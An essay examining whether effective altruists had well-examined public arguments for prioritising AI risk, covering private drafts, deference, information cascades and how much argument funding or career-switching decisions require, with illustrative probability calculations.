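A commenter who writes as Thrasymachus gave Dai the best defence of private drafts. An author can pick the critics most likely to improve the work, and those critics have more reason to take trouble over it because they know the author will take them seriously. The author can also correct embarrassing mistakes before they go on the permanent record, and publish only when willing to stake a reputation on the result. This is sensible, but it depends on the author eventually publishing, and Garfinkel was complaining about arguments that nobody had published at length.

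Frankness is another good reason to keep early work private. A member of LessWrong's team told Dai that people who represent an organization can't chat freely in public, and that an offhand remark often attracts critics who miss its point. But people can speak freely in private and still publish a careful argument afterwards.

The work takes time. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, said that polishing a comment for the public took him three to five times as long, often long enough that he lost the motivation to write it. For a funder, though, the time looks small beside the money at stake. Karnofsky spent 70 hours on his two posts, which is less than two working weeks. A full case that took ten times as long would have required about four months of one person's work.

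Karnofsky also thought that publishing brought little in return. Because his organization couldn't make its full case to a general audience, it got few helpful criticisms from that audience and relied on people who already knew the subject. This is partly circular, since readers can't find the flaw in a step they haven't seen. He gave better evidence in a later post, writing that after nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised something new and changed his organization's views. Much of that reasoning was about charities and far more complete than the AI posts, so missing detail can't fully explain the poor response. He allowed that his organization might be partly at fault for failing to learn from critics who were right.

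The danger of releasing harmful information mattered most to MIRI. Soares worried that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. He compared such understanding to probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of systems that can. The worry does not seem to apply to most of the classic argument, since nobody can build a stronger AI system from the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to seek power. It is harder to dismiss for arguments about the speed of progress, because explaining what present systems lack may show developers what to add.

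The remaining reason, fear of looking foolish, does apply to the case for AI as a cause. Karnofsky thought some people would see Open Philanthropy's interest in AI as alarmist and hostile to technology, while others would see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident. He also said Open Philanthropy had largely managed this risk by taking more time and care over what it published. So the obstacle was mostly the time required, and a funder of that size could have paid for more of it.

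### Dai's comment and the costs to outsiders

Ngo posted a summary of Adamczewski's piece on LessWrong, and Dai's response shows how private discussion can discourage public discussion. Dai guessed that people had already discussed the piece at length in private, as a Google document. He said this discouraged him from commenting, because anything he wrote might repeat a conversation he hadn't seen. Some of the open questions in the piece seemed to him to have fairly obvious answers, but he couldn't tell whether Adamczewski had never heard those answers or had found them unsatisfactory, and he doubted that Adamczewski would be around to say. Instead of giving his answers, he referred Ngo to comments he had left under an earlier post and asked whether anything in the new piece was especially worth discussing in public.

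Some objections remained after the thirteen helpers had given their feedback. A LessWrong commenter noticed that the text left out a position, which the helpers had either missed or mentioned without getting the text changed. Shah, one of the helpers, raised his doubts about early warnings in public, but outsiders could not know whether he had already raised them on the draft or what Adamczewski had replied.

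According to Garfinkel, other would-be critics kept quiet because they assumed that "some Google doc" covered the missing step. Howie Lempel added that nobody could know whether they had finished catching up on the literature, and that many people won't risk making a point until they know that nobody else has made it. Their silence makes the argument look more settled to the next person who has doubts.

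Getting into the private discussion depended partly on luck. Under *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, Dai said that he had seen a couple of important, still unpublished drafts only because he found out about them by accident and asked for an invitation. He was also more anxious about commenting in private than in public, because he worried that he would lose future invitations if he made a dumb comment. Shah had felt the same, though not strongly or often. Frankness was supposed to be one of the main advantages of private documents, but people who want to be invited again have a reason to be careful there too.

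Unwritten criticism can also make a less-discussed idea look better than it should. When someone found Christiano's approach to safety research more promising than MIRI's, Wei Dai worried that Christiano's looked better only because it was newer and had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their criticisms. Dai was comparing research programmes, but the newer arguments for AI risk could have benefited in the same way. Critics had published more of their objections to the classic argument, so its weaknesses were easier to find.

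A similar bias affects which opinions people hear. In *Ask me anything* on the EA Forum, the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, wished that more researchers would write up their views, even briefly, so that others could see how much researchers disagreed. Otherwise, he thought, catchy views would seem more common than they were, because people are more likely to pass them on. Soares listed the effect on donors among the drawbacks of MIRI's policy, since they would see less of the work and find it harder to know whether it deserved their support.

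### Private views once they became public

In September 2021, Ngo wrote a Google document for a debate with Yudkowsky, and the debate's editors later published it with its comments. Part of it discusses the comparison between AI and human evolution, which Garfinkel had wanted somebody to work out. Ngo doubted that human abilities came from a major change in how the mind works, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two species separated fairly recently. He thought the gap in achievement came largely from culture. Chimpanzees never evolved to learn skills from an accumulating stock of knowledge, whereas developers train AI systems on human language from the start. AI should therefore not get a sudden boost from gaining access to culture late in its development.

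The comments contain substantive scrutiny. Beth Barnes challenged Ngo on an early draft, arguing that predicting the world and influencing it might be much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science are. Yudkowsky thought that an international ban on advanced AI would take an effort on the scale of a world war. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which makes control easier. Yudkowsky changed his mind somewhat, and they agreed that the world could probably replace a crucial part of that chain within ten years but not within two. Ngo came to think that the risk from AI was higher than he had believed, but he found some of Yudkowsky's arguments less convincing than he had expected.

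An ordinary article would probably have left out most of this, including the changes of mind. But the document is far from a finished case for AI risk. Ngo introduced one set of estimates as wild speculation within a framework he had only just thought of. Yudkowsky often stated conclusions without giving reasons, for example that governments would not come close to a certain level of effort before the world ended. He declined to argue in detail about what present systems would need to match people, because he thought nobody who understood the matter would describe it correctly in public. Ngo called this a big sticking point and asked how they could get past it without spreading dangerous information. Even in this document, then, readers can't check one of the most important claims.

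Publication didn't bring much good criticism either, which would not have surprised Karnofsky. One reader argued at some length that narrow AI systems could do most of what people want from general ones, but other public replies included a pun on Ngo's name and a report of a broken link.

One document from 2021 can't show what people were saying privately in 2016, and these participants may have written more carefully because they expected a wider audience. AI Impacts' interviews with four researchers also recorded some opinions that had mostly gone unwritten. Shah, one of the four, summarized the interviews in the Alignment Newsletter. All four were optimistic that safety problems would be solved "by default" and were "relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk".

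This supports the claim that insiders had thought critically about the classic argument, but it is awkward for anyone who uses private discussion to defend the movement's priorities. Some of those insiders were not persuaded by the argument, while newcomers were still choosing careers because of *Superintelligence*.

### Which premises survive

The reply most weakens the premise that few people had criticised the arguments in detail. That premise is probably false if it means that few people had examined the arguments at all. It holds up much better as a claim about public writing, which was mainly what Garfinkel complained about, because private comments don't add to the public record.

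The newer arguments also appeared in Russell's book and the paper on learned optimization, so the premise that they existed only in short posts was already too strong. The reply weakens that premise further only if somebody had a fuller version in private. Garfinkel was well placed to see one, because he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and helped colleagues with drafts, but he hadn't come across thorough versions of several important arguments. Dai's experience shows that even a well-connected person could miss a document, so a fuller version may have existed. But until someone produces it, that possibility gives little support to the arguments.

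Private discussion also doesn't repair the gaps in the classic argument unless somebody can say how it filled them. It is most useful for defending the people who took part in it. A grantmaker who had spent months questioning researchers may have had good reasons that were never published. A biology student wondering whether to switch to AI had the book, the posts and some advice, and could benefit from the unpublished reasoning only by trusting the people who had seen it.

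## The reply that people were right to defer

Deference means adopting a view because someone you trust holds it, without checking the reasons. Deferring to those people may have been perfectly reasonable. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer without having read any of the studies, and they would be foolish to wait until they had.

Whether the biology student was right to defer depends a lot on what the student was relying on. Someone who trusts Christiano about how developers train AI systems is deferring to expertise, since he has worked on the subject and other researchers can check his claims. Someone who trusts Bostrom about the probability of a catastrophe because he is a famous Oxford philosopher is deferring to reputation. Someone who thinks the risk is high because everybody at a conference seems to think so is deferring to apparent consensus. These are easy to confuse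 because experts often have good reputations and a consensus may consist of experts. But success in philosophy may be little evidence that someone understands machine learning, and people may agree because they have all read the same book.

### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defended a very strong form of deference. Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, argued that on almost any question people should go by the balance of opinion among those at least as well placed to judge, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally good judge.

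His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about a tree, but Adam is still 80% confident it is an oak, while Beatrice is only 40% confident. An outsider who knows nothing else has no reason to favour either of them and should say 60%. Over thousands of trees, the outsider would do better by averaging their estimates than by favouring Adam or Beatrice. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows, so they should say 60% too. Adam may want to go a little higher because of the shape of the leaves, but his 80% already takes the leaves into account.

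Lewis thought a person who knows much less than another should simply defer, as someone with a sundial should accept the time on an atomic clock. He was also wary of people who think they have found a decisive objection. For example, a student in an introductory economics class may conclude that a minimum wage must reduce employment, but professional economists know that argument and still disagree about the policy.

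By the same reasoning, a biology student who noticed a hole in *Superintelligence* should have suspected that AI safety researchers had already noticed it. In some cases they had, but the student would have been wrong to infer that they had filled it, since some researchers, such as the four whom AI Impacts interviewed, weren't convinced either.

Most epistemologists reject such a strong rule, so a person who follows it should apparently defer to them and abandon it. Lewis admitted that his answer, which exempts the rule from itself, was inelegant. But someone can reject the strong rule and still think a student should give a lot of weight to the views of people who have studied a question for years.

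### Who counted as an expert

Deference reliably leads to true beliefs only if the trusted people are good judges of the question and those who defer to them have an accurate idea of what they think. If the argument for deferring is that many of the trusted people agree, they must also have reached their opinions at least partly independently.

It wasn't obvious who could judge AI risk well. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether much more powerful explosives were on the way. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. He also notes that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, and discounts the specialists' opinion because believers may be more likely to take up the subject.

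AI risk has both problems. Machine learning researchers knew the most about existing systems, but most of those Karnofsky's team spoke to had spent little time on the risks. People who worked on the risks full time had thought about them much more, as the physicists had thought about atomic bombs. But many had taken up the work because they already found the case convincing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a field that people enter for varied reasons. Nobody could check their record at predicting AI catastrophes, either.

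Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer when the relevant experts disagree and nobody can tell which group is more reliable. He thinks a contrarian with a good record should make people less sure of the usual view and more willing to investigate, but isn't enough reason by himself to adopt his view. This advice would have supported taking Yudkowsky and Bostrom seriously, but it gives much less support to the feeling Garfinkel remembered, that AI was by far the most urgent problem.

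### Acting on an argument with missing steps

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, thought people could reasonably act on arguments they hadn't fully checked, as long as they knew which steps they were taking on trust. He compared this to using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and Lean will treat the step as proved and check the rest. Similarly, someone can write "because Nick Bostrom says so" beside a step in the case for AI safety. They can still believe the conclusion, but they now know what sort of information should change their mind.

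Shlegeris hadn't done this when he first heard the case for technical work on AI safety. It convinced him at once, and he saw only later that it had skipped some reasonable objections. AI might grow more powerful only gradually, some other technology might transform the world first, or it might be too early to do useful technical work. He says these objections have pretty good answers but doesn't give them, so a reader of his post is left with three gaps in the argument.

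People who only defer may never learn the arguments that experts find persuasive, and may not recognize a counterargument that ought to change their minds. Shlegeris recalled that in 2015 his student group at Stanford argued a lot about causes and was sceptical of what the movement's organizations thought. By 2020 the student groups he talked to seemed less independent. He suspected that much of the change came from the movement presenting a more consistent view, because in 2015 people disagreed so constantly that everyone was aware they couldn't all be right.

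Shlegeris also wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been in the movement. Ngo replied that this isn't true where the movement is systematically wrong. If AI risk were not a big deal, for example, people who had been in effective altruism longer would tend to have worse opinions about it, and they wouldn't notice because the people around them would be making the same mistake. Another commenter suggested that the movement might accept this danger, as investors do when they back many start-ups and expect some to fail. Ngo answered that a start-up with a bad idea eventually runs out of money, but a movement with a mistaken idea of how to do good can keep attracting money and spending it on the wrong thing.

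In a later comment, he distinguished between the opinions of other effective altruists and those of knowledgeable people in general. This helps explain why Lewis could urge effective altruists to defer more in 2017, while Garfinkel thought in 2020 that they had deferred too much. Effective altruists may have given too little weight to outsiders' opinions and too much to each other's.

### How twenty endorsements can carry the evidence of two

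The number of people who agree can also be misleading. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so wide agreement rests on little independent evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the standard model in 1992 in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose twenty people choose, one after another, between working on AI and working on biological risks. One is the better cause, and at the start each is equally likely to be. Each person looks into the question privately and has a 70% chance of getting evidence that points to the better cause. They can see what earlier people chose but not why. If what they infer from those choices exactly offsets their own evidence, they follow their own evidence.

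1. Anna's evidence favours AI, so she chooses AI.
2. Boris's evidence also favours AI, so he makes the same choice.
3. Clara's evidence favours biological risks. But she can tell that Anna and Boris both had evidence for AI, which makes two pieces of evidence against her one, and she chooses AI.
4. David knows that Clara would have chosen AI whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and also chooses AI.

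Everyone after David reasons in the same way. A piece of evidence for AI is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to turn up if AI really is the better cause. Two independent pieces therefore give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. If all twenty endorsements were independent, the odds would be (0.7/0.3)²⁰, which is about 23 million to 1. But eighteen of the twenty people would have chosen AI whatever their own evidence was, so the odds are still only 5.4 to 1. (If Boris would have tossed a coin when the evidence was balanced, his choice tells the others less, and the odds are only about 3 to 1.)

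These people are all being reasonable. In this model the crowd settles on the wrong cause about 16% of the time, whereas a person who relied only on their own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time. Clara is right to conform, but doing so hides her evidence from everyone who comes later. If all twenty had voted on their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong only about 3% of the time, counting a tie as half a mistake.

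A couple of public critics can also upset a cascade like this. If two people announced that their own evidence favoured biological risks, they would cancel out the evidence from all twenty endorsements, and the odds would be even again.

Real people discuss their reasons and say how sure they are, so nobody should take the model as a description of what effective altruists did. Karnofsky started out as a sceptic and spent a long time on the question, so he plainly wasn't just copying. But opinions can be worth much less than their number suggests even if nobody copies outright. When people's errors are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so averaging a hundred guesses makes it ten times smaller. If the typical individual error is σ and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of *n*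 opinions is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If people's errors have a correlation of only 0.25, averaging a hundred opinions cuts the error by about half, the same as averaging four independent ones. Effective altruists who had read the same book and talked to the same advisers might easily have had errors at least that correlated, though nobody has measured this.

Lewis recognized this problem. Suppose Adam is at 80% and has moved Beatrice from 40% to 60%. If Charlie, who starts at 40%, averages all three current opinions, he gets 60%, whereas the average of their original opinions is about 53%. Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's new opinion is Adam's. Lewis's solution is for people to keep two numbers, one based on their own view of the evidence and one that also takes account of what others think. They can act on the second but should usually publish the first,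 because it is more useful to anyone combining opinions.

### What effective altruists remembered

In Garfinkel's 2020 Q&A, a reader named John Halstead asked whether deference was to blame and also wondered whether people had shown too little modesty. Garfinkel thought there had been "too much epistemic deference within the community". He also repeated a point from Asya Bergal, who had written for AI Impacts, that people often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic the movement's leading figures were about AI.

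If Bergal was right, even someone who trusted reliable people could have gone wrong. A student might have become very worried to agree with researchers who were less worried than the student supposed. Two months earlier, Shlegeris had similarly written that people could be too ready to believe what full-time effective altruists thought, or what they wrongly imagined those people thought.

Another participant in Garfinkel's Q&A remembered how such misunderstandings might have started. In 2016, and to some extent in 2017, people had long discussions about what brief, cryptic remarks meant. These remarks had passed through several people and supposedly came from an authority. At one point people were worried because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning that they expected very advanced AI soon, but nobody seemed to know which people or how soon. The participant thought that everyone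 involved would have done better to take an online course in machine learning, look up some facts or write down their own thoughts.

This is one person's memory of one circle, so it can't show how common the behaviour was. The same person disagreed with much of Garfinkel's account, in particular his belief that average views had shifted a lot in the previous three years. The participant recalled that the main positions of 2020 were already recognizable in mid-2016, and that by the summer of 2017, well before Christiano published his post on takeoff speeds, staff at key organizations were saying that other ideas had replaced Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture of the risk. Most people the participant could think of still held roughly their 2017 views. The participant attributed the change to the arrival of younger people trained in machine learning, who tended to agree with Christiano.

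Shah corrected part of this. He had studied programming languages and Christiano theoretical computer science, and Shah suspected that they and others had turned to machine learning because they thought it was the more promising approach to safety. The participant conceded the point but still thought that more people with a machine learning background had joined.

If the participant was right about the dates, the case for deferring to the classic argument is weaker. Some of the people newcomers trusted had moved away from it by 2017, at least three years before Garfinkel's interview came out. A student who read *Superintelligence* in 2018 and assumed it represented what safety researchers believed would have been deferring to a view many of them had given up.

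The participant also remembered deep disagreements that people had mostly stopped discussing, and had shared an office for months with colleagues whose views seemed "really off" and never raised the subject. Groups can reasonably pursue different ideas when arguing isn't resolving their disagreements. But an outsider who sees them all working on AI risk could easily and wrongly assume that they agree about why it matters.

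### Probabilities without reasons

Later in the Q&A, two commenters, FCCC and Habryka, argued about how much readers can learn from a bare number. FCCC complained that effective altruists often wrote things like "I have 80% confidence in this" without giving evidence. Habryka replied that nobody has to give evidence along with a probability, and that a number is at least less ambiguous than a phrase such as "pretty sure". Others pointed out that stating a number takes far less time than explaining it, and that a number deserves more weight the more accurate the person's past estimates have been. FCCC accepted that a forecaster with an excellent record could change people's minds with a number alone, but thought that most people on the Forum had no such record.

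FCCC gave an example in which sharing confidence levels without the arguments behind them does harm. One person knows arguments A and B and is 90% confident of some claim. A second person knows A, B and a further argument, C, and is 80% confident. If they share only their numbers, the second person may move up a little, in case the first knows something new. Splitting the difference would take the second person to 85%, but they had already considered everything the first person knew, so the extra confidence comes from counting A and B twice.

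Lewis would probably say that the 90% might still be informative, because the two people may weigh A and B differently and neither can be sure of having weighed them correctly. That is a good reply in principle, but unless people give their reasons, nobody can tell a fresh judgement from a repeated argument.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10%. In another exchange in the thread, one of Garfinkel's readers suggested that people convinced by the classic arguments should adopt roughly that figure as a rule of thumb. Garfinkel replied that the arguments might support a much higher figure for someone who was really convinced, and that he believed Ord had reached his by weighing several possible views. If some of those views came from other researchers, anyone who averages Ord's figure with theirs is counting their views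 twice.

### When deferring was good enough

Students can't investigate everything, so they need a way to choose whom to trust. A set of notes called *Epistemic deference* suggests closely checking a random part of a person's argument, looking at how their bets and predictions turned out, or seeing whom other smart people defer to. The last method is quick, but it is also how a cascade starts. The notes quote Shlegeris as saying that he mostly hadn't thought about which causes mattered most, but had made friends with people whose judgement he trusted and "let them convince me".

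Deferring could be a sensible way to decide. Suppose a student talked to several safety researchers, found that they had become concerned in different ways, and asked what they doubted. The student would have had good reason to take AI risk seriously, even though the researchers had published little, because the student would have heard their actual views and some of their reasons. A funder such as Open Philanthropy could do this far more thoroughly, and the reply is most convincing for people in that position.

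The reply is least convincing for someone who picked up a general impression around 2016 or 2017 that all the clever people were very worried. That person couldn't tell how many of the endorsements were independent, and may have been wrong about what the clever people thought. The decision could still have turned out well. Garfinkel himself wasn't confident that the movement had put too much into AI, since so few people were working on it in 2017. But he thought the movement should be nervous if it had reached the right answer from badly mistaken beliefs.

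Advisers also had duties that their readers didn't. A student who trusts an expert makes one decision, but an adviser who does so may influence hundreds of people, each of whom may look like another independent supporter of the argument. Advisers could have prevented much of this by saying which parts of the argument they had checked and whom they were trusting for the rest.

Lewis acknowledged that if everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover the experts' mistakes. So the reply can excuse many individuals, but not a whole movement in which too few people examined the arguments.

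People who defer can at least decide in advance what would make them stop, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommended in 2025. For someone who had accepted the classic argument on trust, one obvious reason to stop would be learning that leading safety researchers no longer found it convincing.

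## How much argument a decision about money or careers needs

People can lose confidence in an argument and still be right to go on doing what it led them to do. Someone who took up AI safety because of *Superintelligence*, and then learned that many safety researchers doubted the book's argument, might still have no better use for their time. So gaps in the argument don't show by themselves that anyone chose badly. The complaint also needs its last premise, that urging people to switch into a field requires better-examined arguments than effective altruists had. Four different decisions are at issue, and they may not need the same amount of argument:

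- **Studying whether the risk is real.** This costs some researchers' time, and what they find helps with every other decision.
- **Funding a neglected field.** The money could have gone elsewhere, but a funder can spread it over many projects and stop if they disappoint.
- **Advising people who already suit the work.** A machine learning researcher gives up fairly little by moving to alignment.
- **Urging people to leave good work elsewhere.** If a biologist moves to AI, the world loses whatever that person would have done about pandemics.

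Garfinkel supported studying AI risk and advising people suited to the work to pursue it. He told Lempel and colleagues that people should take any claim of an existential risk extremely seriously, even if they don't think the argument for it is right. He was more cautious about funding, and though he wanted the field to grow, he warned against committing too many resources before anyone had worked out how the arguments fit together.

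He objected to urging people to switch, partly because people get much more done in a field that fascinates them and suits their talents, and where they already have contacts and background knowledge. He was thinking of biologists, people designing better institutions, and people working on the worst outcomes of climate change.

When Lempel asked what it would take for the arguments to be good enough, Garfinkel called a full academic book a high bar. He thought that someone who knew some economics and had five free hours a week could usefully write a 20-page post where there was now a 10-page one. He also wanted more people to write down what had persuaded them personally, even if they repeated each other, because trying to write out an argument that seems tight in conversation often reveals a gap.

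### The case for acting without a finished argument

The main reply appeals to expected value, which weights how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability. The Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk* opens with a thought experiment of Parfit's that illustrates why longtermists think even a small chance of extinction can justify a lot of work. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and human extinction. He thought the difference between the war and extinction was much greater than the difference between peace and the war, because extinction also prevents all the generations that would have followed.

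Neglectedness strengthens the case. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that a movement with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year could reasonably stake them on something so important if nobody else was working on it effectively, but would have preferred a bigger movement that could hedge more. Another replied that this could be "dangerously wrong", because the same resources might have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations.

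Garfinkel made a related argument in a short EA Forum post (as bgarfinkel). He wrote that when people first hear of a possible existential risk, they may reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of turning out terribly by default. In about nine cases out of ten, studying the risk properly would make them less worried. People have had a chance to become less worried about climate change because it is fairly easy to study, but misaligned AI is hard to study, so their worry about it stays near where it started. AI could therefore end up ranked as the top risk mainly because nobody can analyse it well. Garfinkel thought it could still be rational to put AI first, since a clearer view might make the risk look much worse.

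In the same post, he noted that when arguments can't move people far, their conclusions depend a lot on where they start. He sometimes had the sense that people who were very worried about AI started with a probability of catastrophe near 50% and wanted evidence to lower it, while he started low and wanted arguments to raise it. An argument that triples the odds of catastrophe moves someone from 1% to about 3%, or from 50% to 75%, so two people can agree on how good the argument is and still disagree about what to do.

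Open Philanthropy made its own case for acting on incomplete arguments. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, and he regarded them as equally good. He thought the best philanthropy would often look like the second grant, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for farming research that helped bring about the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

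Karnofsky argued that funders would miss such opportunities if they insisted on strong evidence, expert agreement or a full written justification. He feared that his staff would avoid a promising grant because the case for it was too complicated to explain to outsiders. Causes that are easy to explain usually have plenty of supporters already, so a funder who always demanded a clear public argument would gradually move away from neglected causes. He applied this reasoning well beyond AI. At a research event held by Open Philanthropy (2017), he described hits-based giving as a consistent theme of the organization's work.

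This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a funder must publish a complete argument before it spends anything, but a much weaker one to Garfinkel, because Karnofsky's essay limits the approach. Karnofsky wanted readers to be able to see the main considerations on each side, the premises a decision depended on and what they could do to reach a confident opinion of their own. He also thought it arrogant to imply that one's favourite cause is clearly the best, especially if that implies other people's work on other causes is unimportant. Garfinkel worried that effective altruists were giving almost exactly that impression.

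Karnofsky wrote mainly for large donors who had time to look into a question deeply. He conceded that people who didn't already trust his organization would not always find enough in its write-ups to take it at its word. A student choosing a career is in much the same position as those readers.

It is also hard to tell whether a bet on AI safety has succeeded. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get* (December 2016), Wildeford offered $1,500 for a study of how often this kind of giving succeeds. It is easy to see that the contraceptive pill worked. But if there is no AI catastrophe, that could be because the research prevented one or because there was never much danger. A funder therefore can't learn much from its record and has to rely more on the argument.

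### A biologist's choice

An invented example shows when the quality of the argument matters. Suppose a biologist could work on either biosecurity or AI safety, and would get three times as much done in biosecurity. Suppose also that the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes this century is 2%, and that a given amount of work reduces either risk by the same small fraction.

We can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with the rule of thumb from Garfinkel's Q&A, which was 10% for people convinced by the classic arguments and about 1% for people who aren't convinced but still expect AI to become very powerful. We can then score each career by multiplying the probability, in percentage points, by how much the biologist would get done in it.

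| Chance of AI catastrophe | AI safety career | Biosecurity career | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 | AI safety |
| 6% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Equal |
| 1% | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Biosecurity |

Moving to AI does more good than staying only if the right figure is above 6%. If the biologist is convinced by the classic argument and it is sound, moving does two thirds more good, but if the right figure is 1%, it does five sixths less.

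More generally, if *b* is the chance of a biological catastrophe and a person is *k* times as productive in biosecurity as in AI safety, the advice flips when the chance of an AI catastrophe is *k* × *b*. For a machine learning researcher who is three times as productive in AI safety, *k* is one third, and the advice flips at about 0.7%. That researcher should choose AI safety whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% or 1%, so doesn't need to know whether the classic argument works. This is a good reason to ask for less argument before advising the researcher than before urging the biologist to switch.

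The size of the future may be a reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets, but it doesn't help the biologist choose which existential risk to work on. An existential catastrophe would destroy the same future whether AI or a virus caused it.

But the other assumptions matter a lot. Garfinkel thought he would probably rate other human-made risks as less likely than Ord did, because killing virtually everyone seems very hard and civilizations have recovered from major collapses. He said he hadn't thought enough about future biological weapons to be sure. If the chance of a biological catastrophe were only 0.3%, the advice would flip at an AI risk of 0.9%, so even someone who put that risk at 1% should tell the biologist to switch.

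Neglectedness can have as large an effect. If AI safety has so few people that one more achieves six times as much there, the original 6% threshold falls to 1%. But it isn't obvious that AI had such an advantage. Todd estimated that 18% of the movement's highly engaged members worked on AI in 2019 and only 4% on biosecurity, although many people outside the movement work on infectious diseases.

The example also shows why the risk is worth studying before giving advice. Suppose the biologist thinks 10% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure. The average is 5.5%, just below the threshold, so the biologist should stay in biosecurity and can expect a score of 6. If a study could establish which figure is right, the biologist would move in half of cases, for a score of 10, and stay in the other half, for a score of 6, which averages 8. For a hundred such biologists, the study would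 be worth the same as 33 extra careers in biosecurity.

No study would settle the matter completely, but one that pointed to the right figure only 70% of the time would still raise the average to 6.65, which makes it worth about 11 careers. Five hours a week is very little compared with that.

### Would better arguments change what people do?

A researcher asked Garfinkel what people would do differently if someone wrote the missing case for a sudden jump and it tripled everyone's confidence that one would happen. The researcher never wrote that case.

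Garfinkel answered that beliefs about the size of the risk at least implicitly influence many people's decisions about careers, research and donations, and how much attention the movement's broader organizations give to AI. He saw the question of a sudden jump as one of the main ones behind people's pessimism. He therefore hoped such a large change would affect how much of the movement's attention went to AI, and thought it should also affect which scenarios researchers studied. He admitted he had no more concrete picture than that.

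The researcher then put the objection more strongly, saying that tripling the probability of a sudden jump probably wouldn't change what 90% of people should be doing. That estimate allowed for how tractable and neglected each problem is, what each person is good at, and how much work is useful whether or not progress is sudden. The researcher was studying acausal trade, a theory of how agents might cooperate without any contact, and would have carried on even if the probability had fallen to a third. Garfinkel didn't answer this stronger version.

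The 90% could well be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a sudden jump, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30% with a jump and 2% without one. The total risk is then 4.8%. Tripling the chance of a jump raises the total to 10.4%, which is above the biologist's 6% threshold. But the machine learning researcher should work on AI in both cases, and a biologist who is ten times as productive in biosecurity, and whose threshold is therefore 20%, should stay there. The argument changes the advice only for people near their threshold, and there may not be many of them.

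Some of Garfinkel's other remarks also support the objection. In the same thread, he said it was at least plausible that AI researchers should concentrate on sudden scenarios even if those scenarios are relatively unlikely. Enough research might solve a technical safety problem, whereas preventing a bad outcome from becoming permanent might take international institutions far stronger than any that have existed. He had some discomfort with this idea that he hadn't fully worked out. But if he was right, people could become much less confident that a sudden jump will happen and still have good reason to study it.

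Even so, 10% of a movement with perhaps 2,000 highly engaged members would be 200 careers, at a time when estimates of the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers were still below 100. The objection also weakens the case for urging people to switch. If most people should do the same thing whether the argument is strong or weak, the argument gives most of them no reason to leave their current work.

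### Being right for poor reasons

Garfinkel conceded that the movement may have put about the right amount of money and talent into AI despite serious mistakes in its beliefs. Another commenter in the thread thought it would be better to look for particular grants or career changes that had been mistakes, and wasn't sure there were any.

A good result is still a poor reason for confidence here, because the right allocation changes as the field grows. Take the biologist again, at a time when one more person achieves six times as much in AI safety, so that switching is better if the risk is above 1%. An adviser who believes the risk is 10% says to switch, which is good advice even if the right figure is 3%. If the field then grows sixfold and the value of adding one more person falls in proportion, the threshold rises to 6%. The adviser still says to switch, but with a risk of 3% the biologist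 should now stay in biosecurity. Nobody had a reason to notice the adviser's mistake while the field was tiny, because it didn't change the advice.

In another short post, bgarfinkel explained why organizations like those in effective altruism find it hard to notice such mistakes. A company like Zoom can tell fairly easily whether it is on the right track. The Centre for Effective Altruism can count the new connections people make at its conferences, but it is much harder to know how much good those connections do. He therefore thought such organizations should put more weight on self-scepticism than start-up advice suggests.

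Garfinkel's example was SpaceX, which Elon Musk says he founded largely to reduce the risk of human extinction by helping people settle other planets. Garfinkel found it hard to see how the company's work reduces that risk much, because even after a nuclear war Earth would have a far more hospitable climate than Mars, and bunkers on Earth would probably protect people better. A group can be talented, energetic and successful by most measures and still work on the wrong thing for its stated purpose.

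### What an adviser should be able to show

Garfinkel acknowledged that if people concentrate too much on the weaknesses of the arguments about AI risk, they might give the risk less priority than it deserves. A rule that nobody should fund or enter a field until someone has written a complete case for it would be far too strict. It would have ruled out early work on many real dangers and prevented some of the research needed to write the case.

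The narrower rule that still holds is that people should need more argument when a decision gives up more, and when a plausible change in the probability would reverse it. Open Philanthropy could reasonably fund a field this small on an incomplete case, provided it said which premises it was relying on. Karnofsky (2016) gave a reason for such openness when he wrote that philanthropy, especially hits-based philanthropy, unavoidably depends on many judgement calls. An adviser could tell a machine learning researcher to consider working on alignment because of a modest but real risk.

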